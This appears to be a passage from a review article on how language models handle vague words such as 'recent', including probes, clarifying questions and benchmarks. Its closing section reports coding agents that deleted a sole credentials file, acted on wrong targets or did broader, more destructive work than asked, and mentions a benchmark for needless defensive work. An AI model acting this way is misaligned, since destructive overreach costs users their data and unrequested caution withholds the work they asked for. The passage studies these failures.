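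This suggests that the models could work out what the user believed but often judged whether the claim was true instead. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the right answer was always "yes" and an instruction that just made models more agreeable would also have raised the score. It is also easier to tell whether a user holds a belief than how strongly she holds it, so a model could pass this test and still change the probability it takes "possible" to mean when it disagrees with the speaker.

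### What a probe shows

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it has a separate record of what Sonia believes, so they also train probes on its internal activations. When a probe accurately predicts a property on texts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property.

Much of that information may be obvious from the words. Suppose every strict user in an experiment writes "the very latest papers" and every lenient one writes "fairly recent papers". A probe could tell the two groups apart perfectly, but so could a program that looked for the word "latest". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with two other scores. The floor is what simple features of the input can already predict, and the ceiling is what somebody could predict using everything in the input. The useful figure is then:

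share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from the floor to the ceiling when those are 0.5 and 0.9, but four fifths of the way when they are 0 and 0.75.

Garg's main experiment shows that a raw score can also mislead in the other direction, by falling when the network has not got worse. A small network learned to combine the results of several studies, which required it to infer how much the studies really differed. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the new data also contained less information, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The network recovered 78 per cent of the headroom before the change and 82 per cent after it.

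Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including a claim that they represent their users' demographics. Some held up against a floor based on the input text, but the text largely explained others. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical claims. Probes on 22 models could recover how good the evidence for a claim was, even though the grades the models stated did not reflect it. Simple word statistics did better than the probes, and after allowing for them, almost none of the probes' success remained.

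The choice of baseline also matters for *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models combine adjectives with nouns correctly. Probes predicted the right answers better than a random baseline in every model and at every depth. Beating a random baseline is weak evidence of combining, though, because many of the answers may be predictable from the adjective alone.

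Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) used a better baseline in an earlier study of adjectives, *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*. They tested whether models represent which words belong on the same scale, such as "warm" and "hot". For models whose activations they could read, they represented each scale by adding the vectors of its weakest and strongest words, then ranked all the scales by their similarity to a given adjective. A model would score 1 if the right scale always came first and 0.5 if the right scale always came second.

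| Collection of scales | BERT-large, in context | Fixed word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | 0.853 | 0.842 |
| Crowd | 0.805 | 0.716 |
| Wilkinson | 0.997 | 0.983 |

The fixed vectors, which are the same in every sentence, did nearly as well on two of the three collections. So the test mostly measures general knowledge about the words, which a model can have without adjusting their meanings to context.

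Lin and colleagues also tested an inference that depends on what else the speaker could have said. People who hear that rain is "likely" tend to conclude that it isn't certain, but people who hear that a film is "good" don't usually conclude that it isn't excellent. The models, which included GPT-4, captured these differences poorly, although they encoded a good deal of information about the scales. A model may therefore rank "excellent" as stronger than "good" and still misjudge what a speaker meant by choosing the weaker word. These are old models, and the study doesn't address thresholds.

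### Changing an internal state

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes, because the probe is trained only to predict a property from the model's activations, whether or not later layers use that information. For instance, a probe could find the date of a user's last literature review in the activations even if the model chose papers by the average cut-off for "recent".

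An intervention tests whether a model uses information in its internal state by altering that state. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". When the researchers copy in a small part of the model's internal state from a second text, in which the colour is red, the answer changes to "red". Copying a random part of the same size does not have this effect.

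They then used texts that give both Anna's belief and the real colour, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The part of the state that held the colour did not mark whether it was the real colour or the one Anna believed. Changing this part altered answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. A different part, which they call a router, controlled which of the two colours the model gave. When they replaced the router with one from another text, the model gave the real colour instead of the one Anna believed, or the reverse, but did not pick up a colour from the other text.

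The results held for three families of models with about 7 billion parameters, but all the texts followed a few simple templates. A search through a large network can also find a part that works for an intervention even though the model doesn't normally rely on it. To check for this, the researchers removed the router during ordinary runs and confirmed that the models were using it.

This makes it less likely that models misread Sonia's "possible" because they can't represent her belief separately from the facts. A model might represent both and select the wrong one, which would also fit the large effect of Nguyen and Salim's instruction. They tried an intervention of their own, reducing the attention that a model paid to the disputed claim while writing its answer. For one small Llama model, accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its ability to judge whether the claims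 were true hardly changed. The other nine models showed smaller effects or none, so the cause may differ between models.

### What models represent about the user

A cup's colour is in the text, but a user's standard for "recent" often has to come from what else the model knows about her. People adjust their readings to the speaker in this way. *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024) gives the example of "bonnet", which a listener will more readily take to mean a hat if the speaker has an American accent and part of a car if she has a British one. The paper expresses this with a formula:

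p(meaning | form, speaker) ∝ p(form | meaning, speaker) × p(meaning | speaker)

The first term on the right is the probability that this speaker would use the word for that meaning, and the second is the probability that she wants to express that meaning. A listener can use an accent to estimate both terms only for a group of speakers, but needs the terms for the individual doctor to interpret her "recent".

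Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, provide the most direct evidence that models represent the user internally and act on that representation. For about 58,000 conversations, they had each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including education, gender, style of interaction and trust in AI. They then trained a small add-on that compressed the model's state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation, had to give the same answers using only those numbers.

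The researchers tested whether these numbers affected the model by shifting them from one attribute value towards another, such as from male to female. In the Llama model, this changed 78 per cent of answers about the attribute, compared with 21 per cent when they shifted the original state in the usual way and 13 per cent with a random shift. The intervention wasn't very precise, since it also changed 37 per cent of answers about the other attributes.

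The shifts also affected the models' responses. Changing the user's apparent intent altered whether a model refused the same harmful request, and lowering the user's apparent income from middle to low made travel recommendations cheaper. The income example comes close to changing the threshold for a vague word, because a hotel that is affordable on a middle income may not be affordable on a low one. But the model would apply that threshold to anyone it classed as low-income, so it would recommend the wrong hotels to a user who had saved all year for one luxurious holiday.

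The study also compared these natural conversations with the artificial cues that earlier researchers often used, in which users state an attribute outright or hint at it with a stereotype. For the Llama model, probes trained on such cues scored 0.99 on similar texts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe for a user's standard could fail similarly if researchers trained it only on sentences such as "by recent I mean two years".

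A model may also group users more by how they write than by what they want. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), researchers gave a model written profiles of 1,500 people and clustered the resulting activations. The clusters reflected the profiles' vocabulary and matched the kinds of books or films the people mostly reviewed no better than chance. The activations may still have contained information about taste, because clustering picks out the largest differences and a trained probe might have found smaller ones.

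Nobody appears to have published a probe or intervention that targets a user's own standard for a vague word. Searches for studies from 2025 and 2026 also turn up none on the comparison class or threshold a model uses for a word such as "tall". The closest published work is about what a character believes, what kind of reply a sender wants, and what sort of person the user is.

### A test for one user's standard

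Researchers could run such an experiment on open models. They would write conversations that imply each user's cut-off for "recent" without stating it, and would need to word them so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting words. One way is to mention two people with different standards and change only which of them is the user. One user writes, "The 2023 trial is too old for me, but my colleague still relies on it." Another writes, "The 2023 trial is too old for my colleague, but I still rely on it." The researchers would vary the phrasing so that words such as "I" and "me" were equally common for strict and lenient users, and vary the years to cover a range of cut-offs. Each conversation would then turn to a different drug and end with the same request to summarize the recent papers.

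A probe trained on some of these conversations should predict the user's cut-off in others, including ones with new subjects and wording. The researchers would compare it with a baseline based on word counts, which should perform close to chance. If the probe did no better than the baseline, the model might still represent the standard in a way the probe couldn't detect, so they would need to check whether the model's choice of papers differed between the users.

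If the probe succeeded, the researchers would copy the relevant part of the state from a strict user's conversation into a lenient user's, just before the model chose its papers. A model that used the standard should then leave out the older papers. It should also change its answer when asked whether a four-year-old review is still recent, but not when asked how long the drug has been on the market. Swapping a random part of the state should not affect the model's choice of papers or its answers.

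A further test could use the colleague's standard. If models handle standards as they handle Anna's belief about the cup, one part of the internal state would hold a cut-off and another would select whose cut-off to apply. Changing only the second part should make the model choose papers by the colleague's standard, even with the same conversation.

The researchers should also include cases where the model is likely to misunderstand the user. Suppose she rejects the 2023 trial and explains two messages later that she did so because it was in mice. If the model's state still corresponds to a two-year cut-off after that, it misrepresents her standard. Resetting that part of the state to its value before the rejection should then bring the missing 2023 trials in human patients back into the summary.

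## Do models notice when a user's meaning is open, and do they ask?

When a user writes only "summarise the recent papers on this drug", the model has to ask how recent she means or guess. Models rarely asked clarifying questions in the WildChat and Bing conversations, but this doesn't show whether they noticed that a request was open.

### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They drew 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a collection whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who was the president?" leaves out the year, and "Who played Annie?" could refer to any of three films.

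Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three settings. In the first, the models answered the questions. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. For the third, GPT-5 nano read the models' responses and recorded whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table gives results for six of the models.

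| | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

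When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, every model except GPT-4 recognised between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when answering the ambiguous questions, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9 per cent of them. Like Shaikh and colleagues, Su and Cardie attribute this to training on raters' preferences.

The evidence that the models recognize ambiguity is weaker than their high recognition rates suggest, because the same nine models also called 30 to 68 per cent of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. GPT-4.1 did better, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. The instructions may have encouraged the models to call clear questions ambiguous, since they defined a question as ambiguous if, among other things, it could refer to different entities or time periods. Asking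 for clarification isn't good evidence of recognition either. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie also ran the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. The models' average accuracy rose from 54 to 67 per cent for clear questions and from 46 to 55 per cent for ambiguous ones. But eight of the ten models asked for clarification of ambiguous questions even less often, and the other two asked as rarely as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate, for example, fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent.

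The passages also made several models less likely to call a question ambiguous. Su and Cardie think these models took the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, without checking whether it still had several readings. That may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better with the passages than without them. The share of ambiguous questions it called ambiguous fell from 80 to 62 per cent, but the share of clear questions it wrongly called ambiguous fell further, from 62 to 36 per cent.

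The low rates of asking are also weak evidence that the models missed the ambiguity, because the prompt in the answering setting told them to answer directly. GPT-5 nano also recorded only explicit requests for clarification, so a reply that began "Assuming you mean the 1982 film" would have counted as a plain answer even though it showed that the model had noticed the ambiguity.

The judging test can't show that a model represents a question's ambiguity while answering it, because its prompt asked the model to list possible interpretations, and the model may have identified them only in response to that request. Researchers could instead use a probe to compare the model's internal states when it answers ambiguous questions and when it answers the more specific versions in AmbigQA. The comparison would need a baseline to account for the extra words, such as dates, in the specific versions.

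### When a question is worth asking

A model that recognises several readings may still be right not to ask. Suppose "recent" has three possible readings in a user's request, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A summary is worth 1 to her if it uses the right reading and 0 otherwise. If the model answers at once, its best choice is the most likely reading, which gives an expected value of 0.5. If it asks, it will learn the right reading, but the time and trouble of replying reduce the value to her by 0.1, to 0.9.

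Now suppose the first reading has a probability of 0.95, perhaps because the user is working through a series of two-year reviews. Answering at once is worth 0.95 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the model should answer.

It can also answer and state its assumption, for example by writing "I took 'recent' to mean the past two years." If the assumption is wrong, the user can correct it and get a new summary. Suppose that this costs her 0.3, because she has to read enough of the first summary to notice the problem and then wait for another. With a probability of 0.5 for the first reading, the expected value is:

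0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.85

| | First reading has probability 0.5 | First reading has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer and state the assumption | 0.85 | 0.985 |

In the uncertain case, asking is slightly better than stating the assumption. If a correction subtracted only 0.1, stating the assumption would be worth 0.95 and would be the better choice there too. Clark and Brennan's account of conversation likewise allows a speaker to make a first attempt and let her partner repair it.

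A general formula for the value of a question appears in Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*:

V(*a* | *h*) = E[max over *y* of E(U(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*)] − max over *y* of E(U(*y*) | *h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's reply, *y* is the result the assistant produces and U(*y*) is that result's value to the user. The first term averages over the replies the user might give. The formula compares the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply with the best it can expect now. In the uncertain case, the question is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0.1 penalty for asking. In the other case, it is worth only 0.05.

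Treating every wrong guess as worthless makes more sense for an ambiguous word such as "bat" than for a vague one such as "recent". A summary of the past two years is still useful to someone who meant eighteen months or three years. If it is worth 0.85 to every user who meant a different cut-off, answering at once has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925, which is higher than that of asking. A model may therefore have good reason to ask less often about vague words than about ambiguous ones.

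When a mistake would do lasting damage, asking can be better than acting even if the agent is almost sure what the user means. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure which table a user wants it to delete, and deleting the right one is worth 1 but deleting the wrong one is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, while asking is worth 0.9. Stating the assumption only after the deletion would be too late to help.

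### Measuring regret

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RegretBench, a benchmark that scores whole conversations by weighing success against the burden of asking questions. Each problem contains an ambiguous request, a list of possible meanings, and the details that distinguish them, such as a city or a year. The benchmark's software picks one meaning at random as the user's hidden intent. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words before it answers. The software matches each question to one of the listed details, and GPT-5 nano writes the user's replies.

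The researchers kept only requests whose ambiguity is apparent from the wording. They kept "What did Bernoulli discover?", because several scientists had that name, and dropped "What is Neymar known for?", because one meaning is far more likely than any other. The score for a conversation is:

reward = 1 if the model settles on the right meaning, otherwise 0, minus the cost of its tokens and any penalties

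A model is penalised for asking questions that don't match any listed detail, asking again once the meaning is clear, and failing to commit to an answer by the limit. Its regret is the difference between its reward and that of a reference planner, a program that chooses among the listed details using the same set of possible meanings. Ta and colleagues also divide the regret by how much the planner gains over answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means its questions gained nothing over an immediate answer.

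| | Right meaning | Questions per problem | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1 but needed nearly twice as many questions, which cancelled out almost all the benefit. These four rewards equal the success rate minus the costs and penalties, as they should, but the published rewards for five of the 16 models do not.

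Su and Cardie also tested GPT-4.1, which asked for clarification on 0.3 per cent of their ambiguous questions. On RegretBench, it asked more than one question per problem. RegretBench's problems have more obvious ambiguities, and its setup lets models ask questions before answering. The contrast is good evidence that how often a model asks depends heavily on the task. However, RegretBench contains no clear requests, so it can't show whether a model would also ask when it didn't need to.

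The regret figures probably exaggerate how badly the models chose. Adding GPT-4.1's regret to its reward gives a reward of about 0.996 for the planner, so the planner must have lost almost no reward by asking questions. About a third of GPT-4.1's regret is the penalty for the tokens it used, and no model that writes in sentences could avoid that penalty completely. Token counts are also a poor measure of the burden on the user, who may find a short question hard to answer. And because the software makes every listed meaning equally likely, asking questions helps more than it would if most users meant the same thing.

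Ta and colleagues also varied how the simulated users replied. When the users replied vaguely, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions per problem instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71 to 67 per cent. When the users sometimes contradicted themselves, it asked 2.3 questions per problem. In a separate test with requests for product recommendations, the three models had normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01. None did noticeably better than if it had recommended a product immediately. This test is closer to a request for "recent papers", because what users want from a recommendation depends on preferences such as price and intended use.

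### Rewarding a useful reply

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough to make it ask them at the right times. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters questions about financial tables. When their instructions required a clarifying question, the model asked one every time, even if the request was clear. When they let it choose, it asked one for 33 per cent of ambiguous requests and 41 per cent of clear ones.

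They then developed a training method called CIGAsk. The model attempts each request five times, asking up to three questions each time, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. GPT-4o plays the user and knows the full request. The score includes the accuracy of the final answer and separate rewards for what the model asks and when it asks.

The reward for what it asks is the counterfactual information gain. Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model and measure how probable the correct answer is under that copy, with the user's reply and without it:

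gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

For example, if the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If it only repeats the request, the probability stays at about 0.2 and the gain is close to zero. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the score.

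In one example, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been told to ask for clarification requested more context, and the user replied that she was asking about the operating loss carryforward. The model then gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period she meant, was told 2019 and answered correctly.

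The copy has to stay frozen because otherwise the model would be scoring its own questions, and the standard would shift as training changed the model. When the researchers trained the model without a frozen copy, it asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests. Its accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many words its answer shared with the correct one.

The reward for when to ask depends on whether people labeled the request ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gains nothing for answering one directly. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed each reward.

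| | Accuracy | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the increase in asking, while the information gain makes the questions more useful. The model asked questions on 26 per cent of clear requests. Because only about 16 per cent of requests in this collection are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its questions would be about requests that were already clear. It asked less often, 6 and 9 per cent of the time, on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on.

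### Recovering details the user left out

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions, without using labels that marked which requests were ambiguous. They had a language model divide detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details. For each description, they hid between 1 and 15 details and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The Qwen3 model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but was told never to volunteer anything. It then wrote a description of the image and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it included, as judged by another model.

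The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those that recovered more details than average. Details the assistant could guess from the request would turn up in most attempts, so they earned little credit. A question that uncovered a harder-to-guess detail raised its attempt above the others.

The untrained assistant recovered 28 per cent of the hidden details and the trained one 78 per cent when they were allowed one question for each detail. Without questions, they recovered 15 and 14 per cent, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. Pranav M R and colleagues also let the trained assistant decide when to stop asking, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details. When the simulated user was patient, it asked roughly two fewer questions than before and recovered less. Training had rewarded it for choosing good questions but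 had given it no practice in deciding when to stop.

The researchers then tested both assistants with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions and took 440 seconds per image, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one, but the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. Its images also came slightly closer to the photographs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, answering questions improved the image by 0.016 with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one.

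Both assistants in this study asked a question at every turn until the person stopped them. The results therefore show that training can improve an assistant's questions, but not that the assistant learns whether to ask one.

### Simulated users who already know what they want

RegretBench, CIGAsk and the image study all use simulated users whose intent is complete before the conversation starts. Even RegretBench's vague and contradictory users give unreliable replies about a fixed hidden meaning. The people in the image study also had a fixed target, because they could keep looking at the photograph. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences may be uncertain or may change.

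A user who has no cut-off for "recent" doesn't fit this design. If a model asks her how many years to go back, she may say "five, I suppose" because she was asked for a number. In training, that reply would count as a recovered detail and earn the full reward. But she might then reject the first four-year-old paper she saw, and a model that had learned to rely on such replies would be badly prepared for this.

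Researchers could give simulated users a purpose instead of a cut-off. One simulated user might be checking whether a drug is safe for patients with kidney disease. She would accept or reject papers according to how much they helped, and if pressed for a cut-off in years, she would give a number that only roughly matched those choices. The model's reward would depend on how useful its final list was for her purpose. A model trained this way might learn to show her two papers of different ages and ask which was more useful, because her choice would be more informative than a number.

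### Settling open words silently

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that a model can do harm by choosing one meaning for an open word, even if the user is satisfied. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a word has several legitimate interpretations and the model picks one in a way that bypasses how people would normally discuss and justify the choice. Their definition covers vague words as well as ambiguous ones, but excludes words that have one clearly correct sense in context.

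They describe three kinds of harm. Users may lose a chance to think about what they want, as when applicants rely on a ranking of law schools instead of asking themselves what "best" means to them. The answer may also hide a value judgement. If a manager asks which candidate is most "qualified", the model may favour productivity over leadership and present the result as a fact about the candidates. And when many people use the same few models, one interpretation can crowd out others across society.

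People and institutions decide what open words mean all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because they do so for enormous numbers of users, users tend to treat their answers as final, and nobody can appeal against those answers as they could a court's ruling. In one of their examples, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't show that the Bible is a borderline case under that rule.

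Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often these harms occur. It is also hard to see what pattern of answers would count against their argument. They cite a study in which models applying the same written principles often reached different verdicts, but say that agreement might have been even more troubling because it would have suggested a single correct reading. Their objection is better understood as one about visibility, since the people affected can't see that a model made a choice or challenge the reasons for it, whether or not models agree.

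Users may not want constant questions. People in the image study could earn a bonus for good results and could answer up to 15 questions per image, but half the time they answered three or fewer. Some may have felt they had already said enough. Still, an assistant that asked about every open word in a request for recent papers would soon reach the number of questions these people often chose to answer. Ta and colleagues cite work by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, who argue that a model should ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden.

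Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. They recommend asking the user in some cases, but also showing interpretations side by side or letting the user switch between a best guess and a list of options. In the earlier calculation, stating the assumption did nearly as well as asking, or better. Stating it would also tell the hiring manager, in one sentence, that the model had ranked candidates by productivity. But it would do less than a question to make her think about what she wanted, since she could just accept the ranking.

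The calculation also counts only the result's value to the user. That is reasonable for "recent papers", where a bad guess mostly affects her. But the meaning the model picks for "qualified" affects every candidate, and the manager may not care which meaning it picks as long as she gets a shortlist. A developer who gave the candidates' interests some weight would have the model ask about "qualified" more often than the manager would like.

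### Measuring how open an instruction is

A fair test of whether a model notices openness needs a measure of how open each request is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose one for laws, policies and other rules, which they call DELTA. They collect cases that a rule might cover and ask a varied group of raters two questions about each, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. A rater scores 1 for a case that the rule only permits, 0 for one that it only prohibits, and 0.5 if the two answers don't fit together. If *x̄* is the average score for a case, the disagreement about it is:

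*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

This is 0 when all the raters firmly agree and 1 when they split evenly. The DELTA score is the average of *d* over all the cases.

The method applies to the instruction "include only recent papers". Suppose ten raters consider three papers on a drug, and each gives a definite verdict.

| Age of paper | Raters who would include it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 0 |
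| 20 months | 5 | 1 |
| 60 months | 1 | 0.36 |

The score is 1.36/3, or about 0.45. If the instruction were "include only papers from the past two years", the raters should agree about all three papers and the score would be 0. But if the researchers had chosen only papers about 20 months old, "recent" would have scored 1. Dong and colleagues therefore say that scores are meaningful only for comparing texts judged on the same cases by the same raters.

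DELTA can also separate two conditions that look the same in an average. The five raters who include the twenty-month-old paper and the five who exclude it may each have a sharp cut-off, so that all the disagreement is between them. Or all ten may say that the instruction neither permits the paper nor prohibits it. Each then scores 0.5, and *d* is again 1, but now because every rater is undecided. The formula splits exactly into a part for each:

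*d* = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) over the raters + 4 × the variance of *x* between raters

The second part is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The smooth curves that researchers fitted to pooled ratings of "recently" couldn't show this difference. But a score of 0.5 doesn't always mean that a case is borderline. A rater may also give these answers because the rule doesn't address the case, which is underspecification rather than vagueness.

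Collecting human verdicts is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had GPT-5 invent cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge them in the role of different people. The simulated scores correlated substantially with human ones in the one area they compared, university rules about speech. Dong and colleagues also wrote some rules that sounded precise but caused disagreement, and others that sounded vague but didn't. The simulated scores distinguished the two kinds of rule, but asking a model directly how ambiguous each rule was did not. Su and Cardie's judging test relied on such direct questions, which is another reason to doubt that its results are a good measure of what a model can recognise.

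DELTA measures how open a text's meaning is. To test a model, researchers could collect openness scores for a set of requests and check whether the model asks what the user means, or states its assumption, more often as the score rises. The scores should come from people, because simulated raters' scores could reproduce the model's blind spots. The raters should also read the whole conversation, since a request for "recent papers" is much less open if the user has just said she last checked in March.

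## Do agents act within what the user meant?

An agent that misjudges what a user means by "clean up" may delete her files before she can object, which is harder to correct than a chatbot's list based on a misjudgment of "recent".

### What "clean up" and "careful" ask for

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are project files, and two are rubbish. The fifth, .env.old, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live service. A cautious agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Qu and colleagues tried four agent products, and three of them deleted .env.old.

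A file's name, size and age are evidence that it is rubbish, but it is rubbish only if the user wouldn't mind losing it. So an agent needs some idea of the user's interests to follow the request at all.

"Careful" also depends on what the user would mind losing. One can say that a precaution is worth taking when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the precaution prevents a loss, *L* is how much the user would mind that loss, and *c* is how much she would mind the time and trouble the precaution takes. Suppose that for a backup, *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.01. If the table holds customers' orders and *L* is 1,000, then *pL* is 10 and the agent should make the backup. If the table holds test data and *L* is 20, then *pL* is only 0.2, and the backup isn't worth the trouble.

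When a user tells an agent to be "careful", her warning is evidence that a loss is more likely, or would be worse, than the agent would otherwise assume. She would have had little reason to write it if she trusted the agent to weigh those risks properly. But the word doesn't specify how likely the loss is or how bad it would be.

### Telling an agent to be careful

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds only "be careful" to ordinary requests and measures how much less an agent deletes or changes. The closest evidence is about security. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on filling in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check, such as a test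 that data fits in the memory set aside for it. In the other version, that code was less secure. Across 20 pairs of tasks, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Agents copied flaws more when told to follow the project's existing style, and less when warned about the existing code or reminded about security, though none of the warnings stopped the copying. So an instruction to be careful changes what agents do, at least when it indicates what to be careful about. A user who writes only "be careful with the database" gives less guidance, and her warning could well have a smaller effect.

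A developer can tell an agent explicitly when to stop. One of the prompts in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives an agent the "ability and responsibility" to quit. The agent must stop if it can't rule out bad consequences from a possible next step, or if it doesn't know enough to judge them. The prompt makes exceptions when another step is definitely safe or when the agent can first find out more without risk. This rule is usable, but the agent still has to judge which consequences the user would consider bad.

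A warning can also make an agent too cautious. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests coding agents for unnecessary defensive work, using 200 pairs of tasks from 50 software projects. An agent that responded to "be careful" by adding checks everywhere would probably do well on a security test but badly on this one. A good experiment on "careful" would give an agent the same warning about two databases, one with irreplaceable records and one with test data. If the agent took more precautions only with the first, it would be interpreting the warning according to what the user could lose.

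It is also hard to check whether an agent followed a vague warning. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents and finds that instructions differ sharply in whether anyone can verify that an agent followed them. A reader can tell from a log whether an agent made a backup before changing a table, but needs to know what the user was worried about to tell whether the agent was careful.

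### "The old one"

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when a request leaves open which thing to act on. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting stale branches (disused copies of a project's code) or restarting a service. They based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each one, they wrote a fully explicit request and then varied it in three ways:

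- how clearly it states the intended action, at four levels
- how certainly it identifies the target, at four levels, down to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects
- whether it places the action on a contained system or a shared, live one

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 requests in all. The agents worked in sealed containers with no human approving their commands. Software compared each container's state before and after the run and recorded whether the agent had done what the user intended, acted on a wrong target, or done something broader or more destructive than necessary.

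Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a range of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, which covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The table shows how the three variations affected those runs. A run can count in both of the last two columns.

| | Only the intended action | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target most certain | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
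| Target least certain | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action least clear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or live system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

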